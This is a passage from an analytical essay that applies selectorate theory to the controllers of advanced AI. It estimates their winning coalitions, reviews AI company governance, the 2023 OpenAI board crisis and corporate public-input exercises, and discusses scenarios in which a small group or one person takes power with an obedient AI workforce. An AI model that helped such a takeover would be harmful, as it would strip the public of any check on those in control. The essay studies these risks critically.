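However, these ratings cover released models, and Forethought points out that companies use models internally for months before releasing them. If AI research speeds up, a few months could become an enormous lead, and the leader might keep its best systems to itself. In the selectorate model, a leader without a credible challenger has no reason to spend anything on supporters, so a lasting lead could make coalition size irrelevant.

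AI systems themselves might refuse some orders. Forethought recommends that developers train them to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups, and that independent groups test whether they do. This is hard because authorities may disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis, and a leader with a capable AI adviser could prepare a convincing justification for almost anything.

A system that refused illegal orders would be a check on the controllers, much as a conscientious officer is. It would also give influence to the judges and legislators who decide what is legal. But the controllers could remove this check by retraining the system, unless retraining required the agreement of people they didn't control.

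### Estimates for three cases

Nobody has measured how many supporters AI controllers would need, so the figures below are rough judgements. They assume that AI can do most of the work of engineers, officials and soldiers but still relies on factories and power grids that people run. The winning coalition includes anyone whose defection would put the controllers at risk of losing power.

Governments make it harder to count supporters. If a company needs a president's support, that adds one supporter. But if the president needs the votes of fifty million people, she passes some of their demands on to the company. The table therefore gives separate estimates depending on whether working elections decide who is in charge.

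| Case | Winning coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) |
|---|---|---|
| A company | 5 to 50 | 100 to 5,000 |
| A national project without working elections | 5 to 500 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| A national project under working elections | Tens of millions | The whole electorate |
| A coalition of states without working elections | 10 to 5,000 | 3,000 to a million |
| A coalition of democracies | Tens to hundreds of millions | Their combined electorates |

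The lower figure for the company is five people, a majority of a nine-member board. The higher figure adds large investors, the engineers who choose the AI's goals, the heads of suppliers the company can't replace, and the officials who could close it down. The selectorate is everyone who could plausibly fill one of those roles.

The estimate should fall if a company trains a leading model while only a handful of people have full access, or if much of its research reaches level five on Epoch AI's scale. It should rise if a staff walkout stops a training run, or if an outside body blocks a new model and the company obeys. Either event would show that the controllers need the people who intervened.

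The estimate for the national project is the most uncertain because it depends on whether elections still decide who runs the project. In 80,000 Hours' scenario, a council of nine officials and company executives controls American AI. If nobody outside the council could replace its members, a chair would need the support of five members, or four besides herself if she has a vote. The upper figure of 500 adds senior military officers, intelligence chiefs, ministers and engineers, whose support would matter as long as the armed forces and the project still depended on people.

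In a large democracy where voters can replace the government and the government can replace the council, the controllers of advanced AI would need tens of millions of supporters. The same organisation chart could therefore fit either this estimate or a lower one. If a court or a newly elected government ordered the project to change course and the project complied, the higher estimate would look right. Autonomous weapons that obeyed one office and couldn't refuse illegal orders would be strong evidence for the lower one.

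The smallest figure for the coalition of states is based on three governments with five essential supporters each, where two governments are enough to keep the controller in place. The largest is based on ten governments with 500 essential supporters each, where all ten must agree.

The voting rule can matter more than the number of members. Suppose ten governments oversee a controller. She needs the support of all ten if her authority lapses unless they unanimously renew it every year, but only one if she keeps it until all ten vote to remove her, because a single government can block her removal. Requiring a supermajority to remove her also shrinks the coalition she needs, since a minority can block the vote.

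A coalition's rules also have little effect if one member can ignore them. If one state owned most of the chips and could run the strongest systems after its partners withdrew, the coalition would in effect be a national project with foreign advisers. The estimate should fall as soon as the state had the technical ability to run the systems alone, even if it had promised never to do so. The estimate should rise if each partner held part of what the systems needed to run, and most of all if a partner had used its veto and the others had stopped.

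## What the theory predicts with few supporters, one, or none

The case against expecting AI controllers to pay for a broad deliberation about values rests on four premises:

1. AI controllers act to keep control.
2. They need only a few supporters.
3. Private rewards are the cheapest way to hold a few supporters.
4. A broad deliberation about values is a public good.

The conclusion is that the controllers will not fund one.

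Each premise has some support. The online essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* remarks that people who run projects to build general AI like power. Forethought thinks a small group, or even one person, could seize power with a loyal AI workforce. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, leaders with small coalitions rely mainly on private goods. Once the organisers of a deliberation published its findings, they couldn't stop anyone from using them.

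Even so, this doesn't show that the controllers wouldn't fund a deliberation. In the worked example, a leader with ten supporters still spends 2.5 per cent of her budget on public goods and keeps 73 per cent to spend as she likes. To rule out a deliberation, the argument needs two more claims: that it would endanger the controllers' position, and that they don't want it enough to pay for it themselves. An open deliberation is probably a coordination good, which supports the first claim. It is harder to know what the controllers want. The essay adds that they will, by definition, somewhat prefer their own values to aggregate ones, but that is true of almost everyone, and people can doubt values they prefer.

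### A few supporters with unusual tastes

When controllers need only a few supporters, the model applies directly, and its prediction depends on what those supporters want. If they want a deliberation, the leader can reward them by funding one, so private rewards may no longer be the cheapest way to keep their support.

In an earlier variant of the worked example, everyone in the selectorate valued public goods ten times as much as usual. The leader with ten supporters then spent 764 of her 1,000 on public goods and kept 160. She had to spend so much because her supporters had little to lose by deserting her, since any successor would have had supporters with the same tastes and provided similar public goods.

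Suppose instead that only her ten supporters have the unusual taste. A challenger can still promise one of them a round of lavish public goods, but he will later fill his coalition with ordinary people, and public spending will fall to 25. A defector would therefore lose most of the deliberation as well as his private reward. The leader can now keep all ten by spending 301 on public goods and 30 on private rewards, which leaves her 669. The deliberation keeps her supporters loyal in much the same way as a private reward does, because only she will go on funding it.

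This works only while the deliberation is still running, because her supporters would keep any published findings under a new leader.

A controller who wanted a deliberation could also choose supporters who agreed with her, so a small coalition could have a strong interest in moral philosophy, even if most would have other interests.

But joining a small coalition may change what people want. One of ten indispensable supporters has a large say in what advanced AI does, but would have only about one eight-billionth of the say in a binding assembly that gave all of humanity an equal voice. Someone who sincerely favoured a broad deliberation before joining the ten may like it less afterwards.

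### A much larger budget

Advanced AI might make the controllers so rich that even a tiny share of their budget would pay for a deliberation. This objection is compatible with all four premises, but if it is right, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

In the worked example, if the leader's budget grows from 1,000 to a million and she still needs ten supporters, her spending on public goods rises from 25 to about 25,000. That is over thirty times the 764 that a leader with a thousand supporters spends from the original budget of 1,000.

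Some kinds of deliberation would be cheap for a rich controller. Paying a thousand people $100,000 a year for ten years would cost $1 billion. But the debate MacAskill describes, with ten billion people taking part for ten thousand years, would use up much of humanity's time. People might be able to spare that time if machines did most other work.

The calculation assumes that public goods cost the same as before. A deliberation consists largely of people's time, which may become more expensive as people become richer. If the price of public goods also rose a thousandfold while the price of private rewards stayed the same, the leader would again spend only 25 on public goods, which would buy a thousandth as much as before. But if AI put most people out of work, their time might cost very little.

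Greater wealth doesn't make a deliberation safer, either. Holding office is now worth a thousand times as much to her, so the 15 per cent lower chance of keeping it costs her about 109,000, up from 109 with the old budget. That is still more than four times her spending on public goods. If she cared less about each extra dollar as she grew richer, the loss would matter less to her, but she might still want power for its own sake. Even if abundance let the controllers afford a deliberation, they could therefore fear it as much as before.

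### When supporters have enough

Very rich supporters might stop wanting more private rewards. This possibility challenges the premise that private rewards are the cheapest way to hold them.

In the worked example, suppose that a private reward above 100 brings a supporter no further benefit. A leader with a budget of a million can then give all ten supporters as much as they want for 1,000. A challenger can do the same, and the only other thing he can offer is public goods, so he promises to spend the remaining 999,000 on those. The leader's advantage over him is the value of one supporter's private reward, which can no longer grow, so she has to come close to matching his offer and spends 809,000 on public goods.

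The result is very different if supporters also stop caring about public goods beyond a certain amount. Suppose spending more than 10,000 on public goods brings supporters no further benefit. The challenger can then offer only a small improvement on what they already have, and a defector risks losing his private reward for good, so the leader can keep her supporters for less than a thousandth of her budget.

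| What supporters want more of | Public goods | Private rewards | Leader's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of goods, without limit | 24,900 | 249,400 | 725,600 |
| Public goods only, once private rewards reach 100 | 809,100 | 1,000 | 189,900 |
| Neither, once both reach a limit | 24 | 952 | 999,024 |

A deliberation has the best prospects in the middle row, but only if supporters reach a point where they have enough private rewards, and they may never reach it. People tire of extra houses sooner than they tire of rank or influence, which they value partly because others have less. A controller could also reward supporters with a say over what the AI does, or with territory in space. Even supporters who wanted more public goods might choose medical research or protection from disasters before a debate about values.

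### How rulers respond to the threat of revolt

The leader in the worked example fears only a rival who wants her job. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add a revolutionary who promises a more democratic system. In their model, public goods make citizens more content, and so less willing to rebel, but some also help rebels to organise.

In the article's numerical illustration, a leader with fewer than 39 supporters provides under 233 units of public goods, and many citizens would like a revolution but cannot organise one. A leader with more than 662 supporters provides over 465 units, and citizens who could organise a revolution are too satisfied to want one. Leaders with between 39 and 662 supporters will face a revolt unless they change their policy. Those with up to 494 supporters prefer to cut public goods to the lower level, while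 those with more prefer to raise them to the higher one.

This suggests that a generous leader with ten supporters could endanger herself by using her surplus to fund an open debate. Citizens might gain enough freedom to organise but not enough to make them content, so a little openness could be more dangerous to her than either none or a great deal.

The source of a ruler's income also affects the choice. When a government bans meetings and censors the press, citizens become less productive and tax revenue falls. Oil income and foreign aid depend much less on what citizens do. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore expected threatened leaders with such income to suppress coordination goods, and those without it to provide more public goods.

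They tested this on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They counted a government as threatened if demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions were together more frequent than five years earlier. Among threatened governments with the smallest coalitions, extra oil or aid income worth 10 per cent of national income was associated with a drop in coordination goods of about a fifth of a standard deviation over the next five years. Such income made no significant difference among threatened governments with large coalitions. The pattern was weaker where the threat was declining.

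The measures are rough, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call their measure of threat "primitive". Their index of coordination goods includes radios per person and the number of general strikes. General strikes also count towards the measure of threat, so the two measures overlap.

*Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2010) examined how long leaders themselves lasted. For leaders with small coalitions, non-tax income worth an extra 10 per cent of national income roughly halved the risk of losing office. The same amount of oil income reduced the risk by about a fifth, but once foreign aid was included in the analysis, neither oil nor aid had a statistically significant effect.

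The article also compares press freedom with earthquakes, which can provoke protest by exposing a government's failings and bringing displaced people together. In countries with the smallest coalitions, a serious earthquake raised protest by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A one-step increase in press freedom on a three-point scale raised it slightly more. Neither had a significant effect in countries with large coalitions.

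Two pairs of African countries illustrate the role of money. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, drawing on the political scientist Nicolas van de Walle, report that Benin and Zambia moved towards democracy after international lenders withdrew support during a crisis. Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire had French financial support, and their governments survived without reform.

AI controllers who lived off automated industry would depend on citizens' work even less than the ruler of an oil state does. This evidence suggests that if protests grew during a deliberation, controllers with few supporters would be more likely to shut it down than to extend it. The evidence therefore strengthens the claim that a deliberation's political effects would be a bigger obstacle than its cost, but it applies only to controllers who still have reason to fear the public.

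### One supporter

A controller might need the support of only one other person, such as an engineer who could shut her out of the AI systems and hand them to a rival. In the worked example, she would keep about three quarters of her budget and pay this supporter nearly all the rest. If the supporter were more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the controller could keep 99 per cent.

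The leader can keep so much because a challenger could choose his one supporter from a million people. If only two people could serve as that supporter, her surplus would fall to 55 per cent. If only one could, the leader would keep nothing. That person would be certain of a place in any leader's coalition, so she would have to match a challenger's offer of the whole budget.

An irreplaceable supporter could therefore be very influential. If the supporter had ordinary tastes, the leader would spend 99 per cent of the budget on private rewards for him. If the supporter cared ten times as much about public goods, the leader would spend half the budget on them. A single irreplaceable engineer determined that humanity should deliberate might achieve more than ten replaceable supporters who mildly liked the idea.

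The engineer's influence would last only as long as he could carry out his threat. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that dictators share power through institutions only when their allies can credibly threaten to rebel. An adviser would not be a supporter in the theory's sense if the controller could lock him out of the systems at any moment, however much she trusted him. The same would be true of the engineer once she could do without him.

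### No supporters

A controller who needed nobody would have no reason to buy anyone's loyalty. Even if she wanted to keep control, spending would not make her safer, so her whole budget would be discretionary surplus. Selectorate theory doesn't predict whether she would fund a deliberation, because that would depend entirely on what she wanted.

She would also have no political reason to fear a deliberation, because nobody could remove her. Going from needing a few supporters to needing none would therefore eliminate both the political danger of a deliberation and any remaining pressure to hold one.

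This case requires the controller to have an obedient army of machines, no rival who could overtake her, no supplier or foreign government that could stop her, and no fear that her own AI will turn on her. She must also believe that she is safe, because a ruler who wrongly thought she was surrounded by plotters might suppress public debate as firmly as one who really was in danger.

### The argument for a single secure ruler

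Some people in online discussions of AI safety think one secure ruler might do rather well. They question the assumption that a controller wouldn't use her surplus to benefit others, because they think rulers have usually done harm for practical reasons. Russian nobles, for example, lived off their serfs' labour and would have been much poorer if they had freed them. Many of the deaths under dictatorships came from famines, which bad information and incompetence made worse.

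A ruler with a highly intelligent and obedient AI would not need to take anyone's labour or land, and she could find out the truth by asking the AI. Many past monarchs risked death or torture if they lost power, so they had reason to be ruthless. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would not have this fear. If she felt even slight goodwill towards other people, she could make them all rich while giving up very little.

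Optimists also expect a single ruler to become a better person, because she would have decades or centuries to hear criticism, ask the AI whether her critics had a point, and revise her values. One version of the argument includes a guess that the risk of a very bad outcome is 1 to 10 per cent, mainly because a sadistic person might take power. Its claim is only that a single ruler would be less dangerous than a world in which many people have AI capable of inventing new weapons.

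Critics reply that rulers treat people worse when those people have less power over them. King Leopold II ruled Belgium fairly mildly while his agents brutalised the people of the Congo. Selectorate theory would attribute the difference to the size of the group he had to satisfy, since Belgium had an elected parliament and the Congolese had no say. Optimists can answer that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with advanced AI could get without forced labour. But a ruler who doesn't need people may still neglect them or drive them out. The early United States, for example, took Native Americans' land though it had little need for their labour.

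A ruler might also impose a religion or ideology out of sincere concern for everyone's welfare. Her AI might not correct her, because many rulers prefer advisers who agree with them and she could demand the same of it. Comfort doesn't reliably make people reflective. Many people examine their lives only when something goes wrong, and a ruler who could have any pleasure on request might never examine hers.

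Neither side has much evidence, since no ruler has ever been completely secure. The optimists are probably right that fear and scarcity explain much of the cruelty in history. It is much less clear that removing fear and scarcity would make a ruler wiser as well as kinder.

Even a kind ruler might not hold a broad deliberation. She could make everyone comfortable, ask her AI what is right and act on the answer, the shortcut that MacAskill called reckless. The optimists expect her to allow free speech, so informal public debate might influence her over time. But she would probably keep the final decision, because promising to obey an assembly would limit her freedom and nobody could force her to do it.

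### Time in office

Long-serving leaders offer some indirect evidence about how security affects rulers. Melnick and colleagues modeled how a coalition grows steadier as a new leader gradually identifies and replaces the supporters she doesn't like.

If the leader likes half of her original supporters and has a 20 per cent chance in each period of identifying each one she doesn't like, a supporter's risk of losing his place starts at 10 per cent. It falls to about 5 per cent after five periods and 2 per cent after ten. As this risk falls, her supporters become more loyal and she can spend less on them. Their loyalty also discourages the public from rebelling, so she has less reason to provide public goods.

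Melnick and colleagues tested these predictions on 165 countries between 1970 and 2019. They measured public goods by how fairly governments provided public services to different political groups. Between a leader's first and tenth years in office, this measure fell by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation, while freedom of assembly fell by 17 per cent. Torture and restrictions on the press both increased.

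Coalition size mattered far more than time in office. Moving from a fairly small coalition to a fairly large one raised public goods by about 0.4 standard deviations and freedom of assembly by 1.1. A controller in her tenth year with a large coalition would therefore probably allow much more open debate than one in her first year with a small coalition.

When Melnick and colleagues compared each leader only with the same leader at other times, the results for freedom of assembly and torture remained statistically significant, but those for the other policy measures did not. The evidence that leaders restrict freedom as they settle into office is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cut public services.

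These results count somewhat against the idea that secure rulers become more generous. Leaders with small coalitions face much less risk of removal the longer they stay in power. In the 2010 study, their risk after five years was less than a sixth of what it had been in the first month. If greater security usually made leaders more generous, some should have spent their growing surplus on the public or allowed more freedom, offsetting at least part of the decline, but the average effect still ran the other way.

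Optimists could reply that even a dictator who has ruled for twenty years may fear a coup, and that only complete security would change how rulers behave. The data can't rule this out. But a controller would probably be fairly secure for a long time before she was completely secure, and the record of past leaders suggests that freedom of assembly, which open deliberation needs, would shrink during that time.

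## What today's AI companies show

The chief executives of today's AI companies already depend on some people and can ignore others, though the companies don't control machines that could replace an army. The companies have also paid for small projects that asked the public how AI should behave. This record is the closest thing to direct evidence on whether AI controllers would fund a broad deliberation about values.

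### Companies as coalitions

Selectorate theorists have studied corporations as well as governments, as Bueno de Mesquita said in the Harvard Growth Lab talk. In a listed company, the shareholders are the selectorate. The winning coalition is often no more than 10 to 15 people, mostly directors and senior managers, according to an excerpt from *The Dictator's Handbook* that Porter & Co. (2024) reprinted.

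Private goods in a company are pay, perks and share options for insiders. Public goods are dividends and a rising share price, but only shareholders get them, so to the rest of the world they are club goods. A chief executive who has to please more shareholders has a stronger reason to raise the share price, but no stronger reason to ask humanity about its values.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2004), in *The Political Economy of Corporate Fraud*, tested the theory on 372 randomly chosen American companies and 91 others that regulators had investigated for false accounts. They estimated coalition size mainly from how many officers and directors a company had and how many of the officers received stock. The average company gave about 4 per cent of its total benefits to insiders. With three more people in the coalition, the share fell to about 3 per cent and growth in the company's market value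 rose by about 10 per cent.

This is useful support for the theory at the scale of a boardroom, which country data can't provide. The support is weaker than it looks, because the effect on performance shrank when the analysis allowed for lasting differences between companies. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith attribute the smaller effect to short records, which averaged 3.2 years per company.

They also found that chief executives with larger coalitions were more likely to face fraud allegations. These executives lose their jobs more easily over poor results, so they have more reason to hide them. By the same logic, the head of an AI company who answered to more people might be more tempted to conceal a failed safety test.

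The excerpt from *The Dictator's Handbook* describes how Carly Fiorina tried to reshape her coalition at Hewlett-Packard. She became chief executive in 1999 under a board of 14 people she had not chosen. By 2001 the board had 10 members, and a merger with Compaq then added five new ones. Directors' pay doubled to at least $200,000 in 2004, although the dividend stayed the same and the shares did badly. She still lost her job in 2005. The founders' sons had fought the merger, and private rewards could not win them over because their families owned so much stock that the share price mattered far more to them than a director's fee.

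### Who can remove the chief executive

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answers to a charity called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the business that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight members of the Foundation's board, including Altman. The Foundation has also announced the appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, which would make nine. If a simple majority is enough, five people could dismiss Altman.

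The investors have much less say, although they own most of the company. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation owned 26 per cent, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors 47 per cent, according to The American Bazaar. Later funding rounds will have changed these shares. Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI filed confidential papers in June 2026 for a stock market listing, without deciding on a date. A listing would bring in many new shareholders, but they could not choose the directors as long as the Foundation kept its special rights.

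Anthropic published its listing plans in October 2026. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a company owned by the seven co-founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, made up of five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and removes most of the directors. If the trustees decide by majority, three of them could replace those directors, and the new directors could replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

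Trustees with no financial interest in the company should care little about a director's fee or a higher share price. In the model's terms, they may be supporters with unusual tastes, which can offset the effect of a small coalition. If any group inside today's AI companies insisted on a broad deliberation, it could plausibly be the trustees, though there is no public sign that they have asked for one.

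The founders' company is what Bueno de Mesquita calls a voting bloc. He said in the Harvard talk that bloc voting makes the true coalition smaller than it appears, because the leader of a bloc controls many votes. If the seven founders decide by majority, four of them control 50.1 per cent of Anthropic's votes. The arrangement starts to expire if fewer than three founders remain in the company for 90 days in a row.

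Amazon and Google will each own more than 5 per cent of Anthropic, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*, but most shares held by strategic partners carry no votes. Employees other than the founders can vote only on a narrow set of issues.

At Google and Meta, the founders' shares carry extra votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a little over half of the votes in Google's parent company, Alphabet, so its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, needs the confidence of those two people. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and has about 61 per cent of its votes, so he could replace any directors who turned against him.

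| Company | Who could force a change of chief executive | Others who could do serious damage by withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Five of the Foundation's directors | Microsoft, other computing suppliers, senior researchers |
| Anthropic | Three of the five trustees, through the directors they elect | The other founders, Amazon, Google, senior researchers |
| Google | Page and Brin together | Senior researchers, chip makers |
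| Meta | Nobody but Zuckerberg | Senior researchers, chip makers |

The numbers are based on majority voting and leave out governments, which can stop a company from selling its products. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with American export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised similar concerns. The leaders of both companies therefore also need the support of some officials in Washington.

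State governments have influence over OpenAI in particular. The company completed its restructuring only after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and made commitments in connection with their reviews.

### The 2023 crisis at OpenAI

Events at OpenAI in November 2023 showed that a company's real coalition can be very different from the one its formal rules set out. On 17 November, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. The other two members were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, the company's president. No shareholder could overrule the decision.

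Brockman resigned the same day. By 20 November, Microsoft had offered both men a new research group and said that their colleagues could follow. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. One of the four directors signed it too. The board agreed to Altman's return late on 21 November, and three of the four directors left the board.

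The directors could remove Altman, but they couldn't find a successor the employees would work for. The employees and Microsoft were therefore essential supporters, although neither had a vote.

Both groups had money at stake. Employees were preparing to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and its collapse could have made those shares nearly worthless. Many also distrusted the board's explanation, so money was probably not their only motive. Their threat to leave was credible because OpenAI couldn't replace hundreds of specialists in a week and a company with enough computers had offered to employ them all.

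The larger coalition did not obviously serve the public better than the smaller one. OpenAI's directors had a duty to a charitable mission. Whether or not they had judged Altman fairly, the people who defeated them had a large financial interest in keeping him. Adding supporters to a coalition helps the public only if those supporters want something the public also wants.

An employee revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023 might have a different result today. Fortune (2025) reported that the restructuring ended Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, which makes OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. But Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, so staff who left for Microsoft could still work with it. Automating technical work would weaken employees' threat to leave, and they may have less influence in a future dispute than they had in 2023.

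### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Their main fear was that AI systems would speed up their own development so much that people could not understand or control them.

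The online user akrolsmir (2026) copied that day's list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier*. The list included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of signatories withheld their names. The next day, the blogger thezvi gave a total of 1,224 signatories in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. On the same day, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was full of "doom" and that tight control of AI would betray American values. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the day after the letter was published that he had discussed the need for a slowdown.

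The leaders' job security could explain their responses, but so could their existing beliefs. Altman had already lost his job once and got it back because of his staff, whereas no vote of Meta's shareholders could remove Zuckerberg. But Anthropic had called for a verifiable way to pause AI development a month earlier, so its employees did not need to pressure Amodei into agreeing with them.

The 2026 letter also tested the companies much less than the 2023 one. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff made a specific demand of their own board and threatened to resign, whereas in 2026 a minority of staff made a request to a government, with no threat attached. Endorsing the 2026 letter was easy for the companies because neither had to change its plans.

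Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the signatories' own company, "They could just stop", according to The Next Web. Other critics suspected that established companies wanted rules that would keep out competitors. The usual reply to Sinofsky's point is that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. This competition makes it harder to tell what the leaders want, because even one who wanted to wait for a public debate might think that waiting would put her company too far behind.

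### What the companies have asked the public

OpenAI launched a programme called "Democratic inputs to AI" in May 2023. It offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would design ways for the public to help decide AI's rules. Nearly 1,000 applicants competed for the grants, according to OpenAI's *Collective Alignment*, the page for an online event about the results. The teams worked on problems such as recruiting people with poor internet access and combining varied opinions into a coherent result. OpenAI then set up a permanent research team to continue the work.

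That team's largest published exercise appeared two years later, in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries read sensitive questions and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI system applying its Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. They differed mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

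Researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt a change to a higher-ranking rule, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules. The participants never reviewed the Model Spec itself, and OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. They also worked separately, so the exercise was closer to a detailed survey than a deliberation.

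Anthropic ran its exercise in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans voted on statements about how an AI system should behave and could add their own. Anthropic used the results to write a "public constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with the company's own version. Anthropic then trained a small test model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well at language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias.

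The public constitution did not replace Anthropic's own, but the company later used a principle from it, about respect for disabled people, to train Claude. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote after asking outside experts for comments.

Meta's community forums are the closest of these exercises to real deliberation. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, discussed in small groups how AI chatbots should behave, and questioned experts. Meta held another forum in 2024, in different countries, on AI systems that act for their users. Meta treated the results as advice, and particular product changes are hard to trace to them.

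| Exercise | Participants | Known cost | Binding? | Change in the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | Ten teams and the people they recruited | $1 million in grants | No | None directly |
| OpenAI survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Not published | No | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Not published | No | One principle added to Claude's training |
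| Meta's forum, 2023 | About 1,500 people in four countries | Not published | No | None clearly traceable |

These sums are tiny compared with the companies' revenues. According to reports cited in SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*, OpenAI expects revenue of about $36 billion in 2026. At that rate, it would take in $1 million, the cost of the entire grant programme, about every 15 minutes. OpenAI was much smaller in 2023, but even then the grants came to no more than about 0.1 per cent of its annual revenue.

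The unpublished costs were probably small too. If OpenAI paid each participant in its 2025 survey $500, which would be generous for ranking between 5 and 20 sets of answers, the total was about $500,000 plus the researchers' salaries. If Meta's 2023 forum cost $5 million, that was about 0.02 per cent of the roughly $28 billion it spent on data centres and other capital that year.

### How to interpret the small budgets

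None of these exercises threatened the people in charge. The companies chose the questions, kept the final decision, and did not ask who should control advanced AI. Selectorate theory predicts this behavior from leaders who depend on few supporters. But a company would also start small if it were testing an unproven method, looking for good publicity, or finding out what its customers liked.

OpenAI presents its work on public input as an experiment. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it said it wanted to consider much broader public input in future and was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. It called its August 2025 survey a first version of the process. *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists this work among the company's investments.

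If these exercises are experiments, spending should grow as the methods improve. The number of participants is a poor guide, because 1,000 well-chosen people are enough for most surveys. It would mean more if OpenAI let groups argue for weeks instead of asking individuals to rank answers, or asked which systems it should build instead of asking about politeness and graphic content. If its revenue multiplied again while the exercises stayed the same, it would be hard to believe that they were experiments.

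A company that mainly wanted publicity would time its spending to the news. It would pay for deliberation exercises before hearings, elections and stock market listings, then lose interest in the results, and it would have no reason to pay for any that it didn't announce. OpenAI announced its grants nine days after Altman testified to the US Senate about regulating AI. The timing could suggest a publicity motive, but this is only one case.

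A company doing product research would recruit people who resembled its customers and ask about behaviour that affected sales. OpenAI's survey partly fits that description, because it required participants to read English and dealt mainly with how a chatbot should answer. But OpenAI released the data publicly, where competitors could use it, and a company doing ordinary market research would avoid that.

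If political risk is the main obstacle, we would expect leaders to spend generously on safer public goods while keeping deliberation small. The OpenAI Foundation fits this pattern so far. After the restructuring, it committed an initial $25 billion to health care and protection against AI's risks, 25,000 times as much as the 2023 grants. But its directors may think that curing diseases does more good than a public debate.

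Meta has paid much more for a binding process on a narrower subject. It gave $280 million to a trust for its Oversight Board, an outside body that decides whether Meta should remove or restore particular posts. Meta promised to carry out those decisions, but it can reject the board's advice on general policy. So even a chief executive whom nobody can remove may give up some control if the decisions involved are small.

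A company's choice between two exercises of equal cost would help show whether it avoids public deliberation because of the political risk or the expense. With $10 million, it could privately survey 100,000 people about a chatbot's manners, or pay 1,000 people to spend several weeks publicly debating who should give advanced AI its instructions. A company interested in better methods would sometimes try the debate. One that always chose the survey would probably be avoiding the political risk, unless it only wanted product research.

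Changes in a company's coalition could provide another test. If a law or a new charter gave board seats to people who valued public deliberation, selectorate theory predicts that the company would spend more on it. If the exercises were only publicity or product research, the change should make little difference. There are so few leading AI companies, though, that a pattern could take many years to appear.

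Today's companies also can't show how leaders would use a large surplus, because they don't have one. Anthropic had revenue of more than $16 billion in the first half of 2026 but has yet to make a profit, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever*. SmartAsset reports that between 2026 and 2030, OpenAI expects to spend nearly $280 billion more than it takes in. Leaders who depend on investors' money and fear losing to a rival have little to spare for a broad debate about values, which would neither bring in money nor help them compete.

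The founders' personal fortunes are closer to a discretionary surplus. Mint reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to philanthropy, and that all their shares could be worth up to $200 billion, which would make the pledge worth up to $160 billion. The Associated Press counts less than a third as many founders' shares, which would reduce the pledge to under $50 billion. The ten-year, $1 billion deliberation described earlier would take about 2 per cent of the smaller sum. The founders could afford this without taking money from Anthropic or causing it to fall behind its rivals, so what they do with the money will be better evidence of their wishes than the company's exercises have been.

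## Who would want a larger coalition, and when

If AI controllers spend more on public goods when they depend on more people, advocates of broad deliberation about values have a reason to enlarge the controllers' winning coalition, or at least to stop it from shrinking. These advocates would need allies, and the model predicts who else would gain from a larger coalition.

### What leaders, supporters and outsiders want

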